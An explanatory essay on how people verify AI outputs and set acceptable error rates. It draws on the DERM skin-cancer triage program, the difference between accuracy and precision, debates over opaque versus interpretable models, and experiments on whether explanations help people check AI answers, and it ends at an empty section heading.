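# How users should verify AI outputs and how acceptable error rates are set

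## What it means to check an AI system and to accept its errors

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort medical images, draft legal documents, steer cars and answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their outputs are wrong. Users usually cannot see how a system produced an output, and many would not understand the process if they could. They still have to decide whether to rely on the system, which is mostly a matter of evidence. Since no amount of care eliminates errors, someone also has to decide how many are acceptable, which is mostly a matter of values. The two decisions are connected because nobody can apply a limit on errors without some way of counting them.

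One example is DERM, a program from the British company Skin Analytics that sorts photographs of moles and other skin lesions into seven classes, from melanoma (the deadliest form of skin cancer) to benign. English hospitals use it on patients whose family doctor has referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. A staff member photographs the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens, and DERM returns a suspected diagnosis. Patients whose lesions are classed as benign come off the urgent list, while cases classed as cancer or pre-cancer go to a dermatologist. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the English health service, allows this use for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

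### Explaining, checking and testing

An explanation is any reason that a person or the system gives for an output, whether or not it reflects how the system produced that output. If DERM labels the mole "benign" and the patient wants to know why, "even edges and a single colour" would be an explanation.

Dermatologists who use DERM, an AI program for skin cancer screening, cannot see the decision process behind its diagnoses, as Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. Their study followed 1,230 lesions through the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital in North West England. In their example, the program might put a 95% probability on a harmless mole and 5% on melanoma, and still output "melanoma" because its designers prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer. A doctor who took that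 label to mean "probably melanoma" would be misreading it. A count of past errors could reveal that "melanoma" labels are often wrong, but the doctor would need an accurate explanation to know why DERM gave this particular label.

An explanation cannot by itself establish that an answer is right. A wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with AI outputs more often, whether or not the outputs were correct.

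Checking means examining a particular output to see whether it is right. To check an AI system's assessment of a mole, a dermatologist examines the mole or removes it so that a pathologist can examine it under a microscope. This addresses the patient's main concern, whether that mole is cancerous. Several English hospitals have had a dermatologist check DERM's proposed discharges, which they call a second read. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, by the publicly funded research group NIHR ARC KSS, reports the results. The second readers overturned 754 proposed discharges, or 36%, and found seven cancers among them, mostly low-risk. They therefore reviewed about 2,100 proposed discharges, or about 300 for each cancer found. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754 patients' lesions.

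Checking takes somebody's time, and the checker can be wrong too. One such error is overreliance, which means following an AI output that is wrong. Earnshaw's team worry about overreliance because the diagnosis DERM displayed matched the laboratory's precise diagnosis in only 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, and a doctor who sees the wrong diagnosis first may lean towards it.

Checking one mole also leaves the next as uncertain as before. To estimate in advance how often the system errs, the hospital needs a test, which means running the system on many cases with known answers. A test might show that a program misses five in every hundred melanomas, but it can't identify which ones the program will miss in new patients.

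Reliable "known answers" are hard to get. Skin Analytics had data on 85,955 lesions from English hospitals, but NICE reports that only 27,747 had both gone through a recent version of the program and reached a final outcome to check it against. NICE's committee was also uneasy that one study it reviewed used a single dermatologist's opinion as the known answer for every lesion that had not been biopsied.

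Verification means both checking and testing, and in practice the two can overlap. Second readers who review every all-clear and record what they find are, in effect, running a test. Seven cancers in about 2,100 all-clears is an error rate of roughly 0.3%, provided the readers missed none.

Checking also stops some errors from reaching the patient, even though the program makes as many as before. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, human review could raise that to about 98%, reducing missed cancers from five in a hundred to about two. The residual error rate is the share of outputs still wrong after checking and correction. The review burden is the share of outputs that a person must check to keep that rate within a limit. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, treats the review burden as commercially more important than accuracy.

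In the same study, one model scored 92.7% across all the office tasks but 31.9% on reconciliation, where the tool has to determine whether a statement reconciles and, if not, by how much it is off. The model did about as well as a coin toss on the yes-or-no question, and it got the amount right far less often. Because a coin toss is right half the time, a buyer who mistakes a demonstration for a test may well conclude from a few yes-or-no examples that the tool works.

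### Error rates and their units

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and it means very little without a stated unit. DERM's figures are per lesion, and patients often have more than one. Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, found that the program flagged 26.7% of the lesions that were not cancer. If a patient has three harmless moles and the errors are independent (they may not be), the chance that the program flags at least one is about 61%, so the error rate for such patients is much higher when counted per patient than per mole.

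The choice of denominator matters just as much for missed cancers. In the same study the program labelled 4 of 67 confirmed cancers benign, which is 6% of the cancers. Set against all the lesions that it labelled benign, those same four mistakes come to 0.8%. Both figures are correct. A company might prefer to print 0.8%, while a patient who actually has cancer should care about the 6%. (All four were basal cell carcinomas, a less dangerous kind. The program caught all eight melanomas.)

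A false negative misses something that is there, and a false positive reports something that is not. Medical papers usually give the complements of these error rates, which are sensitivity (the share of cancers that a test catches) and specificity (the share of cancer-free cases that it clears). Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use melanoma in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* to show how the harms differ. A false positive may cause anxiety and an unnecessary follow-up, while a false negative may leave a patient without treatment.

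Error rates also depend on which cases are tested. The false positive rate for the same product was 26.7% in Marsden's study and 79% in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of lesions. Earnshaw and colleagues counted only lesions that doctors went on to biopsy, which excluded most of the obviously harmless moles that are easy to classify.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

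Accuracy, in its statistical sense, is the number of correct outputs divided by the total number of outputs. It doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, which makes it badly misleading when the thing to be found is rare, because a system that misses every case can still have high accuracy.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma. This rate is realistic, since *Skin cancer screening participation and impact on melanoma incidence in Germany* (Waldmann, Nolte and colleagues, 2012) reports 585 melanomas among 360,288 people screened, or about 16 in 10,000. A program that outputs "no melanoma" for every photograph would be right about 9,980 of the 10,000 people, making it 99.8% accurate, but it would miss every melanoma. A program that catches 95% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of healthy people would be only about 90% accurate, but it would find 19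 of the 20 melanomas.

| Among 10,000 people, 20 with melanoma | Always "no melanoma" | Catches 95%, clears 90% of the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 19 |
| False negatives | 20 | 1 |
| False positives | 0 | 998 |
| Correct outputs | 9,980 | 9,001 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The useless program easily wins on accuracy, and the same thing happens with real data. Marsden's published rates imply about 790 lesions, on which the AI was right about 75% of the time and the doctors about 74%. A program that called every one of those lesions harmless would have scored over 91%.

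The table contains bad news for the working program as well. It flags 1,017 people and only 19 of them have melanoma, so an alarm is right less than 2% of the time. The share of alarms that are right is called precision, and it depends on how common the disease is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision rises to 38% when the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on a group where 6% have the disease, which is the share of urgent skin cancer referrals in England that turn out to be cancer. Averaging sensitivity and specificity into one "balanced accuracy" figure doesn't solve the problem either, because the program in the table would score 92.5% even though 98% of its alarms are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks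 for early cancer in the oesophagus, cautions against balanced accuracy for this reason.

The 99.8% figure comes from a 2025 Associated Press headline about DERM, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate*, which continued "in ruling out cancer". Those words most naturally describe how often an all-clear is right, which is a different measure from accuracy. This measure needs the same care, because in the group of 10,000, the program that never looks also gives all-clears that are right 99.8% of the time. Among urgent referrals, its all-clears would be right only 94% of the time, so achieving 99.8% there would be meaningful.

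### Deciding how many errors to accept

These counts alone are not enough to decide whether a hospital should use the program. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Risk tolerance is how much expected or possible harm a person or body will accept in return for a benefit. DERM might roughly halve the number of urgent cases that go on to a dermatologist, which would help a service short of dermatologists, but it could also lead to a cancer being found late. People can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the risk. The lay members of NICE's committee said they would rather have a suspicious mole examined face to face.

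An acceptance threshold is the error rate above which a system may not be used for a stated purpose. DERM's evaluators set theirs in advance, according to their published *Response* to a commentary on the program's performance. The program had to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and two kinds of early or pre-cancerous lesion. The evaluators thus accepted up to twice the miss rate for some of the less dangerous conditions. A limit on misses is not enough by itself, because a program that flagged every mole would meet it. The right threshold depends partly on the measure chosen and the system's purpose.

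One reference point is the human baseline, the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. In the Marsden study, doctors working from images missed 3.0% of cancers and flagged 28.1% of harmless lesions, while the AI missed 6% and flagged 26.7%. These miss rates represent only four cancers missed by the AI and two by the doctors. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. For the AI's miss rate it was 15.3% at 95% confidence, so the study does not prove that the AI would miss no more than one cancer in ten.

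It is easy to go wrong when comparing an AI with people under "the same conditions." Earnshaw's team found that the AI had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. But the comparison included only lesions that a dermatologist had found suspicious enough to send for biopsy or removal. The dermatologists' "misses" were cancers they had not listed as the most likely diagnosis, and those patients got their biopsies anyway.

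It also matters whose tolerance for errors applies. The provider, here Skin Analytics, makes the system, and the deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that puts it to use. The user is whoever acts on the outputs, such as the dermatologist reading the label. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so somebody asking a chatbot about a rash at home is a user but not a deployer. Earnshaw's team write that DERM's settings can be adjusted to each hospital's preference about risk, so the hospital can influence the errors the program makes.

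The patient may be none of these. A man who skips the doctor because of a phone app's result for his mole takes the risk himself, whereas a hospital that discharges him because of DERM's label imposes the risk on him, even if the program and its error rate are identical. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, states that the use of a system "may affect persons other than the deployer". NICE's guidance requires patients to give informed consent before a hospital uses AI in their care, which returns some of the choice to them, though they still have no say in setting the program's cut-off.

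## Whether tested performance can stand in for an explanation

A hospital that uses DERM can find out how often the program misses a cancer, but nobody can say why it called a particular mole benign. Such a system is called opaque, or a black box. Its developers can inspect every calculation, but there are too many for a person to follow, and a single calculation means nothing by itself. Many of the most capable AI systems are opaque, so it matters whether good test results are enough to justify relying on them.

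The argument that it is enough goes like this:

1. Good outcomes are what justify relying on a system.
2. Testing measures those outcomes.
3. Explanations add little to the evidence from testing, and they may mislead.
4. So people may use a well-tested system even if nobody can explain its outputs.

The premise about good outcomes is a moral one. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) compares it to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, in which a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, where a court can justify its verdict by pointing to a procedure that is usually right, even though courts sometimes convict innocent people. By the same reasoning, a patient whose cancer a well-tested program missed has suffered bad luck rather than an injustice.

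### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The best-known argument that tested performance can stand in for an explanation comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) disagrees with London's conclusion, but it also quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol on electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective against severe depression though nobody knows why.

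London also thinks that the results of good trials are often more secure than the theories meant to explain them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible theory was false. In another trial, doctors gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the group taking them had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

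Explanations are good evidence in fields where people know the causes well. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear its load, and that explanation is a sound reason to drive over it. London's argument applies to fields like medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy. There, he wrote, a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice", because the lost accuracy leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests for patients.

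He adds the conditions that hospitals use a system only for the specific tasks on which its accuracy has been validated, and that researchers first compare it with current care in trials that measure what happens to patients. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison with drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a prescription drug and trust it because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. But the article reports that most medical AI devices had reached the American market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial, only proof that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison therefore supports trusting AI systems that have been through trials like a drug's, which most had not in 2021.

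### Reliability without understanding

Reliabilism is a theory of knowledge on which a process that mostly produces true beliefs, such as eyesight, justifies those beliefs even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They imagine an opaque program that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that, if it is reliable, the staff have good reason to believe that a given dose is right.

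The obvious worry is that a good run of results might be luck. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for signs that the process itself is reliable, and they take four from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They analyse its robustness, which means finding out whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
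- They consider the history of successes and failures in designing and running such systems.
- They draw on the judgement of experts, which Durán and Jongsma think matters most in medicine.

Computational reliabilism requires more than a low error rate. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people for criminality from images of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, computational reliabilism would reject it because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality. That seems right, but it means that someone must be able to say whether the program's inputs are relevant to its answer, even if nobody has to explain the program itself. In the fields London has in mind, the experts may not know whether the inputs are relevant.

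Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the warning and say they are putting safety first, so the program's track record cannot settle which group is right.

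Maya Krishnan, another philosopher who doubts that AI has to be explainable, examined several arguments for explainability in 2020, and Buijsman summarises her replies. One argument is that a doctor cannot justifiably believe an output without an explanation. Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer, that the belief is justified if the system is reliable. Other people want explanations to detect discrimination, and she replies that data on outcomes are enough. A hospital could compare how often DERM misses cancers on dark and light skin without knowing how it works, and developers have techniques for reducing a gap once they find one. This is less help with groups that nobody thought to compare or keep records on.

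People might also need explanations to combine their own judgement with the AI's. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features of a case the system used is enough. Buijsman doubts this, because experiments that showed people how important each feature was found little or no improvement in their decisions.

### Explanations made after the fact

The premise that explanations may mislead concerns a particular technique, in which a second program searches for a simple formula or set of rules that roughly reproduces an opaque system's predictions. The doctor sees this simple version as the explanation. Babic and colleagues stress that developers fit the second program to the opaque system's predictions, not to the original patient data. The opaque system still makes every decision.

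A simple model built to explain an opaque one can only approximate it, since a perfect copy would make the opaque model unnecessary. Suppose a set of rules matches an opaque system on 95 patients out of 100. For the other five, the rules give a different answer, so they cannot explain the system's answer. For the 95, the rules and the system may have reached the same answer in different ways. Some methods fit a separate formula around each case, which improves the match there, but changing a few pixels in an image can then produce a very different explanation, even if nothing that matters to a doctor has changed.

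Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for what doctors gain when a second program explains a black-box system, because the doctors feel that they understand the system better when they don't. Durán and Jongsma add that the explaining program is usually opaque too. A doctor who distrusts a black box until it is explained should, by the same standard, distrust the program that explains it.

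Even an accurate explanation of this sort may be of little use. One common method highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Hatherley and colleagues consider a scan that a system has classed as high risk for breast cancer. The highlighted area might look relevant, but it shows a doctor who disagrees with the classification only where the system's evidence came from, which gives her little reason to change her mind.

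None of this counts against interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow from the start, such as a points score that adds up a patient's age, blood pressure and test results. The calculation that produces the score is also its explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use such models instead of explaining opaque ones. She considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful entries, such as medical records. Rudin and Radin's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019) describes a 2018 competition in which entrants had to build a black box and explain how it worked, but one team broke the rules and submitted a fully interpretable model.

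Babic and colleagues agree that simple models often do as well on structured data, but they expect a real loss of accuracy on images and genetic sequences. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Because the evidence is mixed, anyone who defends an opaque system as more accurate ought to show that it beats the best interpretable alternative. Without that comparison, London's warning about lost accuracy doesn't apply.

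### Hinton's surgeon

In a Twitter post in February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most current AI, described a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate who can explain how they work. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

Ten extra cures per hundred patients is a lot to give up for an explanation. It is also unclear how much the human surgeon's explanation would be worth, since a patient mostly needs to know why an operation is better than the alternatives and what could go wrong, and a doctor can discuss both without understanding the machine. Durán and Jongsma likewise argue that when AI recommends treatments, the physician has to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm ranked them.

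But the example is persuasive partly because of what Hinton stipulated. The test result is already an outcome that patients care about, the machine acts alone, and nobody disputes the figures. A real patient would have to ask whose operations they describe. The following numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Hinton's:

| Patients cured | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 855 of 900 (95%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
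| Advanced cancers | 45 of 100 (45%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |
| All patients | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Here the human is the better choice for every patient. The AI has the higher overall rate only because nine in ten of its patients had early cancers, which are easier to cure. Hinton presumably meant the two surgeons to have similar patients, and a fair trial would ensure that they did. Even then, an average can hide a group that does badly, and a patient with an advanced cancer should care about the 45%.

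A defender of performance can reply that this calls for finer testing rather than explanation. The table exposes the problem by counting cures separately for early and advanced cancers, which doesn't require looking inside the AI surgeon. That reply works for any group large enough to test, but each split leaves fewer cases to count, and a patient with a rare combination of conditions may belong to no tested group. Such a patient would want to know whether the surgeon had noticed what is unusual about them. A human surgeon can usually tell them, but an after-the-fact approximation of an AI may not show it.

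### When conditions change

A test measures how a system performs under the conditions of the test. If basketballs are the only orange objects in its training pictures, an image classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball. It would pass a test on similar pictures but mislabel the oranges in a bowl of fruit. Buijsman mentions a real case of this type, in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

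Using a system can change the conditions under which it was tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have sent those patients home. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but more transparent model, in which they could adjust the weight given to asthma.

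London argues instead that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that it would be a mistake to use those predictions to decide who needs care. He wants researchers to test each system on the exact decision it is meant for, using data from several settings, and then audit it as conditions change.

This is sound advice, but it depends on somebody realising that the decision and the data don't match. Comparing the predictions for patients with and without asthma would have revealed the oddity, but only if somebody had thought to check asthma. If a model displays its weights, any doctor who reads them can see the oddity. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity does damage in two places. One is joint decision-making by clinicians and machines, and the other is the problem seen here, because opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model will work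 beyond the cases used to build it. The pneumonia case is probably the best argument for interpretable models. It gives little support to after-the-fact explanations, which might not have picked up the role of asthma.

### When people act on the outputs

Most AI systems in high-stakes work advise a person who makes the final decision. A test of the system alone measures only the quality of its advice, while patients' outcomes also depend on how doctors respond to it. Hatherley and colleagues think London overlooks this. In 2023 they noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had made patients healthier.

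One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's outputs even after seeing it perform well over time. Hatherley and colleagues report that it is most common among experts, among people who have seen the program make a mistake, and where users regard the program as opaque. A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how a less accurate system could come out ahead. Doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but the doctors follow it in only 20% of cases. An interpretable system is right 90% of the time, and they follow it in 70%. If the cases in which they follow it are typical ones, the share of correct decisions is:

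opaque system: (0.20 × 95%) + (0.80 × 80%) = 83%

interpretable system: (0.70 × 90%) + (0.30 × 80%) = 87%

Hatherley and colleagues conclude that designers have reason to prefer interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is only a prejudice, because a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. This practical argument would no longer hold if training or experience changed doctors' minds. Patients may also not share this preference. The same paper cites research with citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

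People can also trust a good system too much. In an experiment Buijsman describes, recruiters with a more accurate AI did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

The best reply is to test the people and the program together. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs when used by its intended users, and to rely more on clinical trials, at least for the riskier devices. Such tests would measure outcomes, as the premise requires, because they include the users as well as the device. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. An explanation is then another feature of the product, worth including if users make better decisions with it.

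### Reasons owed to the people affected

Some philosophers would object even to a system that passed such a trial, because they deny that good outcomes are all that matters. Buijsman collects several of their arguments. Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around the rules that govern one's life and to have mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vaassen argues that people who get no explanations are less able to shape their lives according to their own goals. Seth Lazar thinks that the power AI systems give some people over others is democratically legitimate only if explanations keep it in check.

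Suppose an insurer's AI system rejects a claim, and the claimant agrees that it has all the facts right but thinks it weighed them wrongly. Learning that the system errs in only 2% of cases does not help her, because she cannot tell whether hers is one of them and has no reasoning to argue against. Buijsman adds that appeals about how a decision was reasoned improve outcomes in the long run, because they help institutions find and correct their mistakes. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking for current AI, since developers often have few ways to fix a fault beyond retraining the system on different data.

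Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe a similar conflict in medicine. If an AI system becomes more accurate and knowledgeable than any doctor, doctors have a professional duty to follow it, all else being equal. But good practice also requires doctors and patients to share information and deliberate together, and doctors can't share the grounds for a recommendation if they can't know them. Durán and Jongsma attribute the conflict to the patient's lack of choice rather than the system's opacity. If the system ranked several suitable treatments and the doctor described their risks and side effects, the patient could still choose according to their own values.

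Another way to meet the demand is to publish facts about the system, including its purpose, error rates, biases and how well human oversight works. This gives people grounds for objecting to the system as a whole, but Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, concedes that it does not help them challenge an individual decision.

Even strong critics of explanations accept part of the procedural case. Babic and colleagues make an exception for AI that allocates scarce treatment, such as a program that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets a dialysis machine when there are too few. There they would use an interpretable model from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. The exception makes sense because patients who lose out can reasonably ask why others came first, and citing the program's high average accuracy wouldn't answer that question.

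Defenders of opaque AI reply that people cannot explain themselves reliably either. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and make up rationalisations afterwards. If a doctor's account of her own reasoning is often invented, then rejecting an AI system because it lacks such an account looks like a double standard.

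How well this reply works depends on what the explanation is for. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between describing how somebody reached a judgement and justifying it. A judge's written reasons may poorly describe how she reached her verdict, but an appeal court can still examine whether they support it. Buijsman likewise argues that human explanations, even when they are imperfect self-reports, are useful because other people can evaluate them. By that standard, machine-generated reasons could also be useful if the people affected can assess them on their merits. But lawyers can hold a judge to her stated reasons in the next similar case, whereas an after-the-fact explanation does not constrain the system's next output.

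### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

Buijsman thinks that nobody can yet give proper explanations of opaque systems. A strict requirement to explain them would therefore ban them from high-stakes work, including work where they would help. He proposes that institutions should have to explain their decisions, whether or not anyone can explain the AI. They can do this if they avoid giving the AI a role in which its output is more or less the decision itself. He offers three examples:

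- A system for hospital patients who may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they know how to interpret.
- In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either of them flagged a possible cancer, the woman went on to further tests. The arrangement saved work and found more cancers.
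- A health insurer lets an AI system pay the claims that it scores highly, and staff regularly check a sample. All other claims go to an employee who decides without any AI assistance, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from a person.

In each case, a human can explain the decision without mentioning the AI. The proposal also fits the evidence on reliance, because it doesn't give anyone the job of correcting a machine that is usually right.

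One drawback of this approach is that the insurer's employees get no help from the AI on the most difficult claims, where they may need it most. In the sepsis example, the doctor can explain the diagnosis using the tests the hospital ran. But if the system failed to suggest the one test that mattered, the explanation will sound complete even though the diagnosis may be wrong. Buijsman's account assumes that doctors keep the skill to notice the omission.

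DERM is a harder case. When a hospital discharges a patient because the program labelled her mole benign, the output is effectively the decision, which is what Buijsman wants to avoid. As with the insurer's automatic payments, the machine issues only favourable decisions and people handle the rest. But a wrongly paid claim costs the insurer money, while a wrong all-clear harms the patient, who is unlikely to contest it because she doesn't know it is wrong. Having a dermatologist do a second read would provide a human reason for every discharge, but would take about 300 reviews for each cancer found.

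## What explanations and sources do for people who check AI answers

An explanation might help someone check an AI's answer, though it can't establish that the answer is right. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help, usually by giving people a task and an AI's recommendation, showing some of them an explanation too, and comparing their decisions. The results look contradictory, because explanations helped in some experiments, made no difference in many, and made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations in others.

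*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only so far as it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that this accounts for most of this pattern. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A list of every weight in a large model would be truthful, but nobody could use it to check anything. A rationalisation that the AI produced afterwards can still be useful if it points to something the person can confirm.

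One standard for judging whether explanations and sources help people check AI answers is complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding, but a lower one would be misleading. If the AI is much better than the person at the task, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them notice any errors.

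### A maze and a list of features

Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. They accept the answer if the route works and solve the maze themselves if it doesn't.

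Even a bad AI is useful on these terms. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest:

team accuracy = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 82%

The usual explanation in these experiments is a list of the features that most influenced the output, or a text with the influential words highlighted. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and lists his age and previous convictions as the main reasons. A judge can see that these are sensible factors, but the list would look much the same if the prediction were wrong. The list may make her more confident if it fits what she already believed, and if it doesn't, she may find it easier to explain away the difference than to reject the prediction.

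An explanation's format matters less than whether a person can use it to check the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can settle a factual question because the person can see whether it contains the answer. Highlighted words in a film review show which words influenced the AI's answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

A list of the features an AI relied on can occasionally expose an absurd mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a smudge outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom help much. An AI often makes a wrong decision for a plausible reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a bad reason. A person who spots the bad reason may then reject a correct answer, and at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

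Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They credit explanations with helping a person and an AI together outperform either alone in only five. Those five involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In three more, the team also outperformed both the person and the AI, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

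The theory risks being circular. If researchers decide that an explanation "allows verification" only after seeing that it helped, no result could disprove the theory. In a fairer test, researchers would predict in advance where an explanation should help.

### Why many answers have no cheap check

The maze is an unusual task, and even there the check works in only one direction. A faulty route shows that the AI made a mistake, but the maze may still have an exit. A small change to the question also removes most of the benefit. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a person who sees only the route to the AI's choice still has to work out the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each exit.

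Many practical questions resemble this harder version. Recommending a treatment implies that it beats the alternatives, so evidence that it works isn't enough. Predictions are also hard to check, because nobody can know today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, and two people with identical records may behave differently. Checking also takes knowledge, and a person who doesn't know what a tumour looks like on a scan learns little from an arrow pointing at one.

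Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested the part about knowledge. Two hundred people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, with help from an AI that was right about 74% of the time. About half of them also saw which words had most influenced the AI. The researchers were interested in the biographies that the AI got wrong, and they scored the difficulty of each by how far people disagreed when they had no AI:

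difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions, as they would be if people guessed.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words followed the AI's wrong answers less often. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased overreliance. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since someone who already has a good idea of the answer can tell that the highlighted words don't support the AI's choice. The evidence is modest, because the interaction with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answers more often than people with no AI did.

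Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were harder. The two results are compatible, because a bigger maze takes longer to solve but a route drawn through it is still easy to check, whereas a biography that could describe either a surgeon or a physician remains ambiguous whichever words the AI highlights. High-stakes decisions such as medical diagnoses are often ambiguous in the same way, and people ask for explanations most often when making them.

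Simple models that people can understand from the start don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that people who saw a clear model with few features predicted its output better but were no more inclined to follow it. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An interpretable model may therefore help a developer who has time to study it, as in the pneumonia case, but hinder a user who has a minute for each decision.

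### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

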